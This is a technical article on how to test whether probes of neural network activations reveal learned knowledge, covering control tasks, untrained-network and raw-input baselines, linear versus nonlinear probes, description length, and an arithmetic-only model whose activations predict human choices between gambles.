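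The obvious control is to shuffle the human choices, so that each gamble gets another gamble's choice share, but this adds no information to the raw score if each gamble occurs only once. Unlike words, gambles mostly don't recur, so memorizing the shuffled shares doesn't help a probe predict those of held-out gambles. The best it can do is predict the average share, which gives an R² of about zero. A probe with an R² of 0.70 on the real choices therefore has a selectivity of about 0.70. For a yes-or-no target, selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

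Published experiments on items that occur only once show this pattern. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. Across six language models, the probes were right 81% to 87% of the time, but only 49% to 52% with shuffled answers, which is about chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average of 33.2% for a three-way classification after shuffling, where chance is 33.3%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole series of labels between sequences, and its controls do no better than predictions from position in the sequence alone.

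Shuffling is still a useful check for mistakes. If a probe can predict shuffled choices on held-out gambles, the same gambles have probably ended up in both the training and the test set. But any probe that has learned a real pattern in human choices will pass this check, even if it learned the pattern entirely from the labels.

A poor control can even make a probe look better. For numerical targets, Liétard and colleagues reported the proportion by which the probe's error was lower than the control's. When they used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the largest error of all the models. It still had the best score on this measure, 0.37, because its control had done exceptionally badly.

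There are two ways to make the shuffle more demanding. One is to give a fixed random label to each value of a feature that recurs across gambles, such as B's probability of paying out, so that every gamble with a probability of 0.5 gets the same label. This is the closest analogue of the original control task, and it measures how well a probe can memorize a label for each probability. The other, which follows Mehrafarin and Konstas's second control, is to group the gambles by their difference in expected value and shuffle the choices within each group. A probe trained on these labels can learn nothing about people except how they respond, on average, to expected value. If a probe trained on the real choices does better, it has found something beyond expected value, though it may still have learned this from the labels.

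### Invented agents

A probe could predict human choices by learning a general rule, so a better control would also need a general rule for the probe to learn. That rule would have to be arbitrary, so that the model can't already have learned it. Simulated choices by invented agents meet both conditions. A researcher draws each agent's preferences at random and applies the same preferences to every gamble. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each agent, with as many labels as for people, and compares the held-out scores.

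Economists use a similar test to check whether a theory fits human choices because it is right or because it can fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, applied it to cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice. They used data on how much money people considered equal in value to each of 25 lotteries. With three adjustable parameters, the theory achieved 95% of the possible improvement over expected value. They then generated 100 sets of random answers that followed only a few basic rules, such as never valuing a lottery less when its prize or odds improve, and the theory still achieved 71% of the possible improvement. Much of its success with people therefore came from flexibility, although it did fit their answers better than the random ones.

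The comparison also showed differences between versions of the theory that their parameter counts would not have revealed. A two-parameter version, which models only how people distort probabilities, scored 91% on people's answers and 51% on the random ones. A version whose only parameter is for the diminishing value of money did about equally badly on both, scoring 18% and 19%.

*Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) connects this test to the shuffled labels by showing that measuring a theory's fit to pure random noise is a special case of Fudenberg and colleagues' method, which also lets the researcher choose more structured data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) still finds cumulative prospect theory quite permissive. On a scale where higher numbers mean a theory rules out more, the general form of cumulative prospect theory scores 0.14, compared with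 0.34 for expected utility and 0.48 for expected value.

A probe on fixed activations resembles such a theory, with the probe's weights as its adjustable parameters. The following example uses made-up numbers. Gamble A always pays $50 for certain. Let x₁ be B's advantage in expected value, in tens of dollars, and let x₂ be the probability that B pays nothing. Suppose that choices follow the formula

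log-odds of choosing B = x₁ + b × x₂

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the share choosing B divided by the share choosing A. The number b expresses an attitude to risk. People, in this example, have a b of −2.4. Two invented agents have the same respect for expected value but different values of b:

| Who chooses | b | Choosing B if it pays $110 with probability 0.5 | Choosing B if it pays $60 with probability 0.9 |
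|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2.4 | 33% | 54% |
| Agent indifferent to risk | 0 | 62% | 60% |
| Agent drawn to risk | 2.4 | 85% | 65% |

Now take two models. A layer of the first holds x₁ and x₂ as separate numbers. A layer of the second holds only the combination x₁ − 2.4 × x₂. Suppose also that x₁ and 2.4 × x₂ vary equally across the gambles and are uncorrelated. A linear probe with plenty of labels, trained to predict the log-odds, would then get these values of R²:

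| Labels | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 |
| Agent indifferent to risk | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent drawn to risk | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffled human choices | 0 | 0 |

Probes can predict human choices perfectly from either model. Controls with shuffled labels don't distinguish the two models, but controls with invented agents do. The first model computes the gamble's expected value and risk, and a probe can weight them to fit any agent. The probe learned the figure of −2.4 from the human labels. In the second model, the activations already contain the human trade-off between expected value and risk, and the probe for the risk-loving agent fails because it can't undo that trade-off.

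If a probe scores the same on people and invented agents, the model's activations are no better suited to predicting human choices than arbitrary ones. The probe's success with people is then no evidence that the model has learned anything about them.

Real results would fall between these extremes, so a researcher would want many agents. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the probe for people gets an R² of 0.70 and the probes for 40 of 100 agents score higher. The result for people would then be unremarkable, but it would stand out if none of the 100 scored above 0.55. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest a summary of this kind, the probability that a theory fits the real data better than it fits a random data set.

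The answer depends a lot on which agents the researcher invents. Agents who choose by the sum of the digits in a payoff would be hard to predict from almost any model, so people would look unusually predictable by comparison. An agent who always makes the opposite choice from people is also useless, because it is as easy to predict as they are. A linear probe can reverse its weights and get the same score. The agents should follow expected value about as closely as people do, and their choices should be about as noisy. Fudenberg and colleagues faced the same problem. When they slightly changed how they drew the random answers, the average improvement on those answers ranged from 59% to 83%.

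Even with well-matched agents, a higher score for people could mean that the model picked up human tendencies from its data, or that people happen to respond to quantities that are prominent in any model that does arithmetic. In the second case, the fit would be real, but the model would not have learned anything from or about people.

Retraining the probe for each agent is essential. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran a related comparison without retraining. They had trained Centaur, a large language model, on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. In four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but predicted those of an artificial agent with matched statistics with only 35% accuracy. This is good evidence that Centaur had learned something specific to people, as expected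 from its training. A probe trained on human choices would probably also do badly on invented agents, even if the underlying model contained no information about people, because the probe itself would have learned human preferences.

Equal scores don't show that a model has learned nothing about human psychology either. A chatbot trained on many texts about risk aversion probably also represents payoffs and probabilities in enough detail for a probe to predict almost any consistent agent. The probe could then score close to the maximum on both people and invented agents, and the comparison would miss the chatbot's knowledge of people. The probe might still need more labels for one than for the other, a difference that description-length measures are designed to detect.

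## Untrained networks and raw inputs as baselines

Two other baselines change the probe's input instead of the labels, which control tasks change. In the untrained-network baseline, researchers run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. In the raw-input baseline, they train a predictor on the model's input instead of its activations. Both baselines use the same human choices as labels, so if the probe on the trained model still scores higher, the labels alone can't explain the difference.

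### Why so much survives random weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, the activations h are

h = W x

where x is the list of input numbers and W is the grid of weights. If the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, random weights almost never destroy information. A linear probe can undo the mixing and recover any weighted sum of the inputs.

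The nonlinear function allows the probe to recover more than that. Take the earlier example of gains and losses, in which g and r are each +1 or −1, people choose B exactly when g × r = −1, and logistic regression on g and r fails. Now pass g and r through three units with arbitrary weights, each of which replaces negative results with zero:

u₁ = max(0, 0.9g + 0.5r)
u₂ = max(0, −0.6g − 0.8r)
u₃ = max(0, 0.3g − 0.7r)

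| g | r | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | 1.43u₁ + 1.69u₂ − 0.91u₃ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The last column equals g × r, so a linear probe on these units can predict every choice. The untrained layer has raised usable information from 0 bits to 1 bit. The probe learns the weights in the last column from the human labels. A real layer has hundreds of such units, and weighted sums of them can approximate many functions of the input. A probe on a trained model can therefore beat a probe on the raw input even if the model's training contributed nothing.

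Transformers with random weights also preserve similarities between inputs. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (Hallee, Rafailidis et al., 2025) uses one as a control for this reason. Similar proteins end up close together in its last layer, presumably because attention, the component that combines information from different positions, picks out similar regions whatever the weights are. Proteins with similar sequences often have similar functions, so a probe can partly predict function from the untrained model's activations.

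Untrained networks also score above chance (0.50) on text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the activations of language models for recognizable features. Detection scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 after training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found signals in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the scenes. The paper describes an AI version in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe had some success at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Such a network still gives every word its own code, so the probe can probably learn from its labels which codes go with praise.

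### How strong the raw-input baseline should be

A raw-input baseline can use the same kind of probe that is trained on the activations, which tests whether the model made the property easier for that probe to predict. It can also use the most powerful predictor available, which tests whether the model is needed to predict the property. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a language model saw test questions during training, requires as a baseline the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions being compared. The neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained directly on the features of the gambles is also a fairly strong baseline.

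A strong predictor trained on the raw inputs is a hard baseline to beat, because the model's activations contain no information about people's choices that the input lacks. If a probe on the activations does worse than this predictor, that isn't evidence that the model learned nothing.

### Drug molecules and robot faults

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Its training reward was based on a standard formula for drug-likeness, so one might expect its activations to reflect what makes a molecule drug-like. The researchers recorded 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes to predict eleven properties. The probe for drug-likeness reached an R² of 0.586. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better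 than chance.

An untrained copy of the network reached 0.581. Across all eleven properties, the largest gain from training was 0.036, for molecular flexibility. The untrained copy did slightly better on molecular size. A S and colleagues tried only one set of random weights, but another set is unlikely to make a difference of 0.005 important.

For the raw-input baseline, the researchers gave the same kind of probe simple counts of molecular features and a standard chemical fingerprint, which records the fragments that a molecule contains. It scored 0.612 on drug-likeness, slightly better than the trained network. When they tested only on molecules whose core structure did not occur in the training set, the baseline fell to 0.568 while the network's score barely changed, which put the network ahead. The researchers think the network's design, which may handle unfamiliar structures better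 than fingerprints do, is a more likely explanation than learned chemistry. They did not run the untrained copy on this harder test, which would have settled which explanation is right.

Neither score is close to 1, even though a formula gives drug-likeness exactly from the molecule's structure. The formula is nonlinear, so a linear probe can't reproduce it. A more flexible predictor would probably have made the raw-input baseline much stronger.

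*FactoryBench* (2026) tests language models on sensor recordings from industrial robots. In one experiment, the researchers gave the recordings as text to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained linear probes to detect whether the robot had a fault and which of six types it was. The raw-input baseline received five summary statistics for each sensor channel, such as the mean and the maximum. The accuracies were:

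| Property | Trained model | Untrained model | Sensor statistics | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a fault | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Type of fault (average of three runs) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The probe for the presence of a fault had a selectivity of 0.34, so it easily passed the control-task test, but an untrained network and a handful of statistics did equally well. Comparison with the guessing rate also makes all three look better than they are, because only 38% of the recordings contained a fault and always answering "no fault" would have been right about 62% of the time.

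The trained model beat the sensor statistics by 15 points on fault type, but so did the untrained model. With only the raw-input baseline, researchers could easily have credited the advantage to training. The experiment could have missed a small effect of training, since accuracy varied by 6 or 7 points between runs and one test set had only 61 cases.

### Where training helped

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, found both outcomes in a single model. It reads a whole number n and writes the next number in its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. The numbers are in base 8, so 173 appears as 255 (2 × 64 + 5 × 8 + 5). Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained linear classifiers on the activations of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, and measured their accuracy:

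| What the classifier receives | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of n | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Encoder after 2,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Encoder after 160,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so any representation that preserves them is enough. For 173, which is 255 in base 8, the last digit contributes 5 and the second-to-last digit, being odd, adds 8, so the remainder is 13. The first digit of the answer is harder because it depends on several input digits and the carries between them. For 173, the answer is 520, or 1010 in base 8.

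On this harder property, the fully trained encoder beat the raw digits by 0.388. The random encoder beat them by 0.245, so training added 0.143. Comparing the trained encoder with the digits alone would have overstated the effect of training by a factor of 2.7. Most of the gain from training had appeared by step 2,000, but the model became good at new numbers only around step 44,000.

How much training helps can depend on its breadth. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained small transformers on between one and sixteen mathematical properties of permutations (reorderings of a list) and probed them for other properties. Untrained transformers gave an average R² of 0.215. Those trained on one property scored slightly lower, at 0.207, while those trained on eight scored 0.308 and those trained on sixteen scored 0.301. Similarly, human choices might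 be easier to predict from a broadly trained science-only model than from a narrowly trained one, even if neither was trained on any data about people.

Protein models show some of the largest gains. Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, compared several models that had first trained on large collections of unlabeled protein sequences with copies that started from random weights. Their measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare categories as much as common ones. For ESM2, a widely used protein model, the results included:

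| Property | Random start | Trained on sequences first |
|---|---|---|
| Local structure, eight categories | 0.321 | 0.531 |
| Location in the cell, ten categories | 0.400 | 0.661 |
| Disordered regions | 0.709 | 0.722 |

The local-structure and disorder scores are from the same test set. Martínez and colleagues trained all the weights on the labels instead of freezing the models, so the randomly initialized copies learned from the labels too. These copies are therefore closer to a strong raw-input baseline than to an untrained network. ESM2 evidently learned something about structure and location from unlabeled sequences that the copies could not learn from several thousand labeled proteins.

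The gain from training is a poor way to rank models of different designs. ProtBert, an older protein model, scored 0.050 on location before training, no better than always giving the most common answer, and 0.578 after training on sequences. It gained twice as much as ESM2 but still scored lower. Because untrained scores differ between designs, the untrained network should match the trained one. Hallee and colleagues used a random transformer with 35 million weights, while one of their own models had 650 million. All the trained models did much better than the random one, but this comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from that of size.

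*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested trained and untrained vision networks of 79 designs. The trained networks were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with an average correlation of 0.355 compared with 0.162 for the untrained ones. The untrained networks still had some relation to human judgment, since those that had more in common with other untrained networks were better at predicting which object people pick as the odd one out (r = 0.67).

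### What the two baselines show together

The trained model can beat both baselines, one of them, or neither:

| Trained model scores higher than | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both baselines | First digit of the Collatz answer | Training made the property easier for this kind of probe to predict. |
| The untrained network only | Flexibility of a molecule | Training improved the activations, but the raw input predicts the property at least as well. |
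| The raw input only | Type of robot fault | The network's design made the property easier to predict. There is no sign that training did. |
| Neither | Presence of a robot fault | The score is no evidence that the model learned anything about the property. |

Even a model that beats both baselines may not have learned anything about people, because training may have taught it only to compute expected values. Conditional probing with expected value in the baseline can help check for this.

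Random networks also differ from one another, so a trained model should be compared with many of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the finding could have come from random computation. The usual formula for such a test is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. If 99 random networks all score lower, p is 0.01. The paper reports that this kind of test eliminates some false discoveries in probing and makes other effects much smaller. It also suggests baselines that are only partly random, such as a trained network with one block of layers reset, or a copy saved partway through training. These can help to show where or when a property became decodable. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses a fully random network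 as a control for models of brain scans.

### Equal scores from different representations

A trained model may still represent the property differently from an untrained one when probes on it score no higher. Training clearly changed SynFlowNet, since only the trained network can design drug-like molecules. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished".

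The same could happen with human choices. In the earlier example with invented agents, a probe predicted people's choices perfectly from a model that represented expected value and risk separately, and also from one that represented only the human trade-off between them. If the first model were an untrained network and the second a trained one, comparing their probe scores would show no difference between them.

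Using fewer labels can reveal a difference between trained and random networks. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a trained encoder and a random one and trained a new decoder, the half that produces the answer, on each. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96.1% accuracy on the trained encoder and 26.9% on the random one. With 50,000, it exceeded 99% on both and reached that level sooner on the random one. A decoder is much larger than a probe, but linear classifiers for the first digit of the answer also showed an advantage for the trained encoder. They needed only a few hundred labels with it, and did worse with the random encoder at every number of labels tested.

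Activations from trained and random layers can also differ in shape, even when a linear probe does equally well on both. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) simulated inputs generated from two hidden numbers. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered the numbers as well from a random layer as from a trained one, but the trained layer's activations lay on a flat plane, while the random layer's lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

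For example, suppose one layer holds only z₁ and z₂, and another also holds z₁ × z₂. A linear probe can read z₁ and z₂ perfectly from either layer. Weighted sums of z₁ and z₂ can reproduce everything in the first layer, but not the product in the second. The paper measures how well such sums reproduce a layer with a reverse R², which was 1 for the trained layer and well below 1 for the random one. The result depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. Without the penalty, the reverse R² fell at some layer sizes even when the ordinary probe had reached its maximum score. The test also suits small simulations better than large models, whose activations vary for many reasons unrelated to human choices and would have a low reverse R² anyway.

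Whether training seems to have helped can depend on the kind of probe. *ProtSent* (2026) trained protein models further to represent related proteins more similarly. Scores mostly rose for a probe that predicts from the three most similar proteins, but mostly fell for a linear probe.

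## Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe may miss information that a layer does not encode linearly. A nonlinear probe can detect some of this information, but it may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the layer. Researchers disagree about which kind to use, and some prefer to measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the information.

### What a linear probe can miss

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which networks store information along curves. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral.

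Suppose a layer places the seven days evenly around a circle and holds only the two coordinates of each point. A linear probe for the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, gets an R² of 0.66 at best, because no weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily all the way around. If the target is the day's name instead, a linear classifier on the same layer can be right every time.

The target also mattered in experiments on a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate, and early researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Other researchers then trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%.

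The same can happen with gambles. In the earlier example of gains and losses, a linear probe on g and r can't predict whether people choose B, but it can perfectly predict whether they choose the riskier gamble, which depends on g alone. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representation should specify the model, the layer, the target and the data.

### The arguments for each kind

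A common argument for linear probes is that networks use their own activations in a similar way. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) quotes Alain and Bengio's reasoning that a network trained to classify things must produce activations that a linear classifier can use, because its last layer is a linear classifier. Linear probes also have less capacity than nonlinear ones to learn the task from their labels, which is why they were much more selective on ELMo.

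The accuracy of linear probes can also depend on what a network was trained to predict. Steier removed composition from the activations of molecular models, then used linear probes to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between two electron levels. For one model design, the probe's R² was 0.53 when the model was trained to predict this gap and 0.31 when it was trained to predict total energy. For another design, the values were 0.44 and 0.08. By analogy, linear probes should predict human choices much better from a model trained to predict people than from one trained on equations.

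In favor of nonlinear probes, Saphra and Lopez pointed out that there is little reason to expect a probed property to be linearly separable, since developers rarely train networks to make it so. The information-theoretic argument also favors flexible probes, because they come closest to measuring all the information the activations contain.

How often the choice between linear and nonlinear probes matters is unclear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no large pretrained language model that used a nonlinear representation for a variable in its computations. They count features that need several dimensions as linear, whereas Lee and colleagues treat circles as exceptions to linearity. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) studied models that forecast time series and found that adding a hidden layer to the probe gave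 gains of at most about 0.1 on the paper's scale.

A flexible probe can also fail where a linear one does. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tested how well probes recover physical quantities from the vision model DINOv3. Errors were larger in intense cases than in moderate ones, and using a small neural network or a small transformer as the probe didn't remove the difference. The activations probably didn't contain enough information to distinguish the intense cases well.

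Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose polynomial probes as a compromise. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same outputs can differ in their final activations only by a reversible linear transformation and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to make the same predictions before and after such a change. If each probe must also be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of terms, with only the weights adjustable, the family has to consist of all polynomials up to some degree.

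Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough to multiply a probability by a payoff. For the arithmetic model's 320 activations, a full degree-2 probe has 51,681 weights, far more than the 13,006 choice problems available to train it. Lee and Kondor use a more compact version, which in its simplest form multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear probe:

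ŷ = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c

This probe needs only 963 weights. A probe of this kind beat a linear one by 0.17 to 0.20 in AUROC on a task about agreement between words, across several Pythia models. But with gambles, the probe could compute the expected value itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had computed it.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of choices between gambles, but only Alice knows which gamble most people chose in each. She wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because it gives the right answers high probability, and likely answers take fewer bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total, called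 the description length, includes the bits needed to convey it.

In the online code, the easier of Voita and Titov's two methods to implement, Alice never sends the probe. She divides the labels into blocks and sends the first without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next. They retrain after every block on all the labels sent so far. The total length is

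L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible answers, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Suppose Alice has 800 labels, each either A or B. The table compares probes on a trained model's activations with probes on the raw numbers, using made-up figures:

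| Block | Labels used for training | Bits per label, activations | Bits per label, raw numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total bits | | 460 | 620 |

If both probes reach 0.5 bits per label on held-out gambles after training on all 800, an ordinary comparison shows no difference between them. Their description lengths differ by 160 bits because the probe on the raw numbers needed more human choices to reach the same loss.

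Voita and Titov tested the method on the real and random word tags from Hewitt and Liang's experiment. On ELMo's layer for isolated words, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Description length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten probe designs tested on this layer, while accuracy did so for only two.

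The method also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word layer with random ones. Accuracy on the first context layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Their other method, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it removes units that add more bits than they save. The probe on ELMo's first context layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Both methods led to similar conclusions.

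Description length could also help when a probe on a chatbot predicts the choices of people and invented agents equally well. If the chatbot already represents what people usually prefer, people's choices should have a shorter code than those of equally noisy invented agents.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue against choosing either the most accurate probe or the simplest one. Their earlier work had shown that the most accurate probe measures the task rather than the representation. The simplest probes do best on representations that make the most obvious clue easy to read. For parts of speech, that clue is the word itself, and looking up each word in a table built from the training data gave 86% accuracy in English. Under one measure of complexity, simple probes did better with a code that only identifies each word than with BERT's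 activations.

Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how well a representation does across the range of complexity. They recommend showing the curve as well, since the area alone doesn't show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

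A linear probe's complexity can be measured by the rank or norm of its weight matrix. To compare linear and nonlinear probes, researchers have shuffled the labels and measured how many a probe could memorize in its training set. This differs from selectivity, which uses held-out examples. There is no agreed definition of a probe's complexity, and the choice of measure can affect the result.

On parts of speech, BERT had no clear advantage over fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The researchers thought the task was too easy, so they had probes reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word codes. In Marathi, it was 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

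For gambles, the harder target would be how people's choices depart from expected value. If performance leveled off at linear probes for a trained model, but probes on the raw numbers needed large hidden layers to match it, the gap between the two curves would show how much of the computation the model had already done.

Small probes are a reasonable starting point. Zhu and Rudzicz found that small probes generally did better on both selectivity and control functions, but that a hidden layer of 40 units worked better without weight decay.

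### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can also test a network by changing its activations and observing how its output changes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't avoid the problem of complexity. The paper examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". A simple algorithm for this works out whether the giver was named first or second and outputs the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on two sentences in which the giver's position differs. They use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the giver's position.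 They copy those coordinates from one run to the other, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its run. If its answer changes as the algorithm's would, the network matches the algorithm in that case.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets these conditions:

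1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input, and the third means that, for any output the algorithm requires, some activations produce it. A sufficiently complex map can connect the activations that identify the input to those that produce the required output, whatever the network does. An algorithm might, for example, first work out which gamble people would prefer and need that answer to get a sum right. If an arithmetic model met the conditions, some map would match it to this algorithm, even if the model had learned nothing about people.

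The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On the sentence task, a nonlinear map matched almost perfectly on held-out sentences, even for Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The nonlinear map failed a separate test on names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn one that works on new cases.

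Causal matching is a stricter test than probing because the network's output has to change in the right way. If a random network can pass this test with a flexible enough map, a flexible probe's success is even weaker evidence. A linear map may miss what the network does, but an unrestricted one can match almost anything, and there is no accepted principle for deciding how complex the map should be.

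Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The intervention then makes gender appear to determine the model's verb. They found similar false matches in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

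### What a linear probe shows about human choices

Human choices depend nonlinearly on payoffs and probabilities, through expected value and through the distortions that prospect theory describes. If a linear probe predicts these patterns from the activations, the network must have computed some of the necessary nonlinear combinations, since a linear probe can't multiply activations together.

A probe on a model's activations must beat a linear probe on the raw input numbers before we can conclude that the model combines those numbers nonlinearly. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p, and both are independent and uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. A weighted sum of p and x then accounts for 86% of the variation in expected value without any multiplication. The probe must also beat a probe on an untrained network before we can conclude that training produced the combinations.

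Even combinations that come from training may have nothing to do with people. Many people give special weight to certainty, so their preference for a gamble may jump when its probability rises from 0.95 to 1. A weighted sum that includes this probability can't produce such a jump, so a linear probe can predict it only if the layer represents certainty differently from other probabilities. An arithmetic model could do that simply because multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged. The probe would then get people's preference for certainty from the human labels rather than from the model.

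## An arithmetic-only model whose activations predict human choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths's experiment with Arithmetic-GPT, a model they trained only on arithmetic, is the closest so far to a test of what a science-only model learns about people. The model never trained on human choices, yet logistic regression on its activations explains 57.7% of the variance in people's choices between gambles, compared with 33.1% for an untrained copy. Training on equations helped, but there are at least three possible explanations for why, and only some involve information about people.

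### A million equations

Arithmetic-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 10 million weights. Zhu and colleagues trained it to predict the next symbol in a million computer-generated equations, such as 30*0.79-261*0.83=-192.93. Most of these equations add or subtract two products. Each product multiplies an amount between 0 and 300 by either a probability or a discount factor, which reduces an amount more the longer people have to wait for it. The model's vocabulary consists of numbers, arithmetic operators and a few special markers, so it can't process words.

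The researchers made four versions of the training data. In the uniform version, all probabilities and all amounts are equally common. The ecological version imitates how often people meet different probabilities and amounts in daily life. The other two are copies of these, ablated so that the model can't learn correct arithmetic. The paper describes the ablation in two ways. According to the main text, half of the answers have the wrong sign, so the model could still learn how large an answer should be. But according to a note under the results, the researchers removed the answers and randomized the signs, so the model would have nothing to calculate.

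The researchers rewrote each choice problem as arithmetic so that the model could process it. A choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110 becomes an expression such as 50-110*0.5=. For each problem, the probe receives 960 inputs, made up of 320 last-layer activations for each of the two gambles and 320 for the difference between them.

### Four sets of human choices

Two of the four datasets, choices13k (13,006 problems) and cpc18 (270 problems, 446 participants), contain choices between gambles. The other two, gershman20 (4,794 problems) and agrawal23 (9,853 problems), contain choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later.

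Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, replaces each payoff x with a subjective value u(x), and each probability p with a weight w(p):

u(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the last. When λ is above 1, a loss matters more than an equal gain (loss aversion). When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With γ at 0.61, a typical human value, a 1% chance is weighted as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%.

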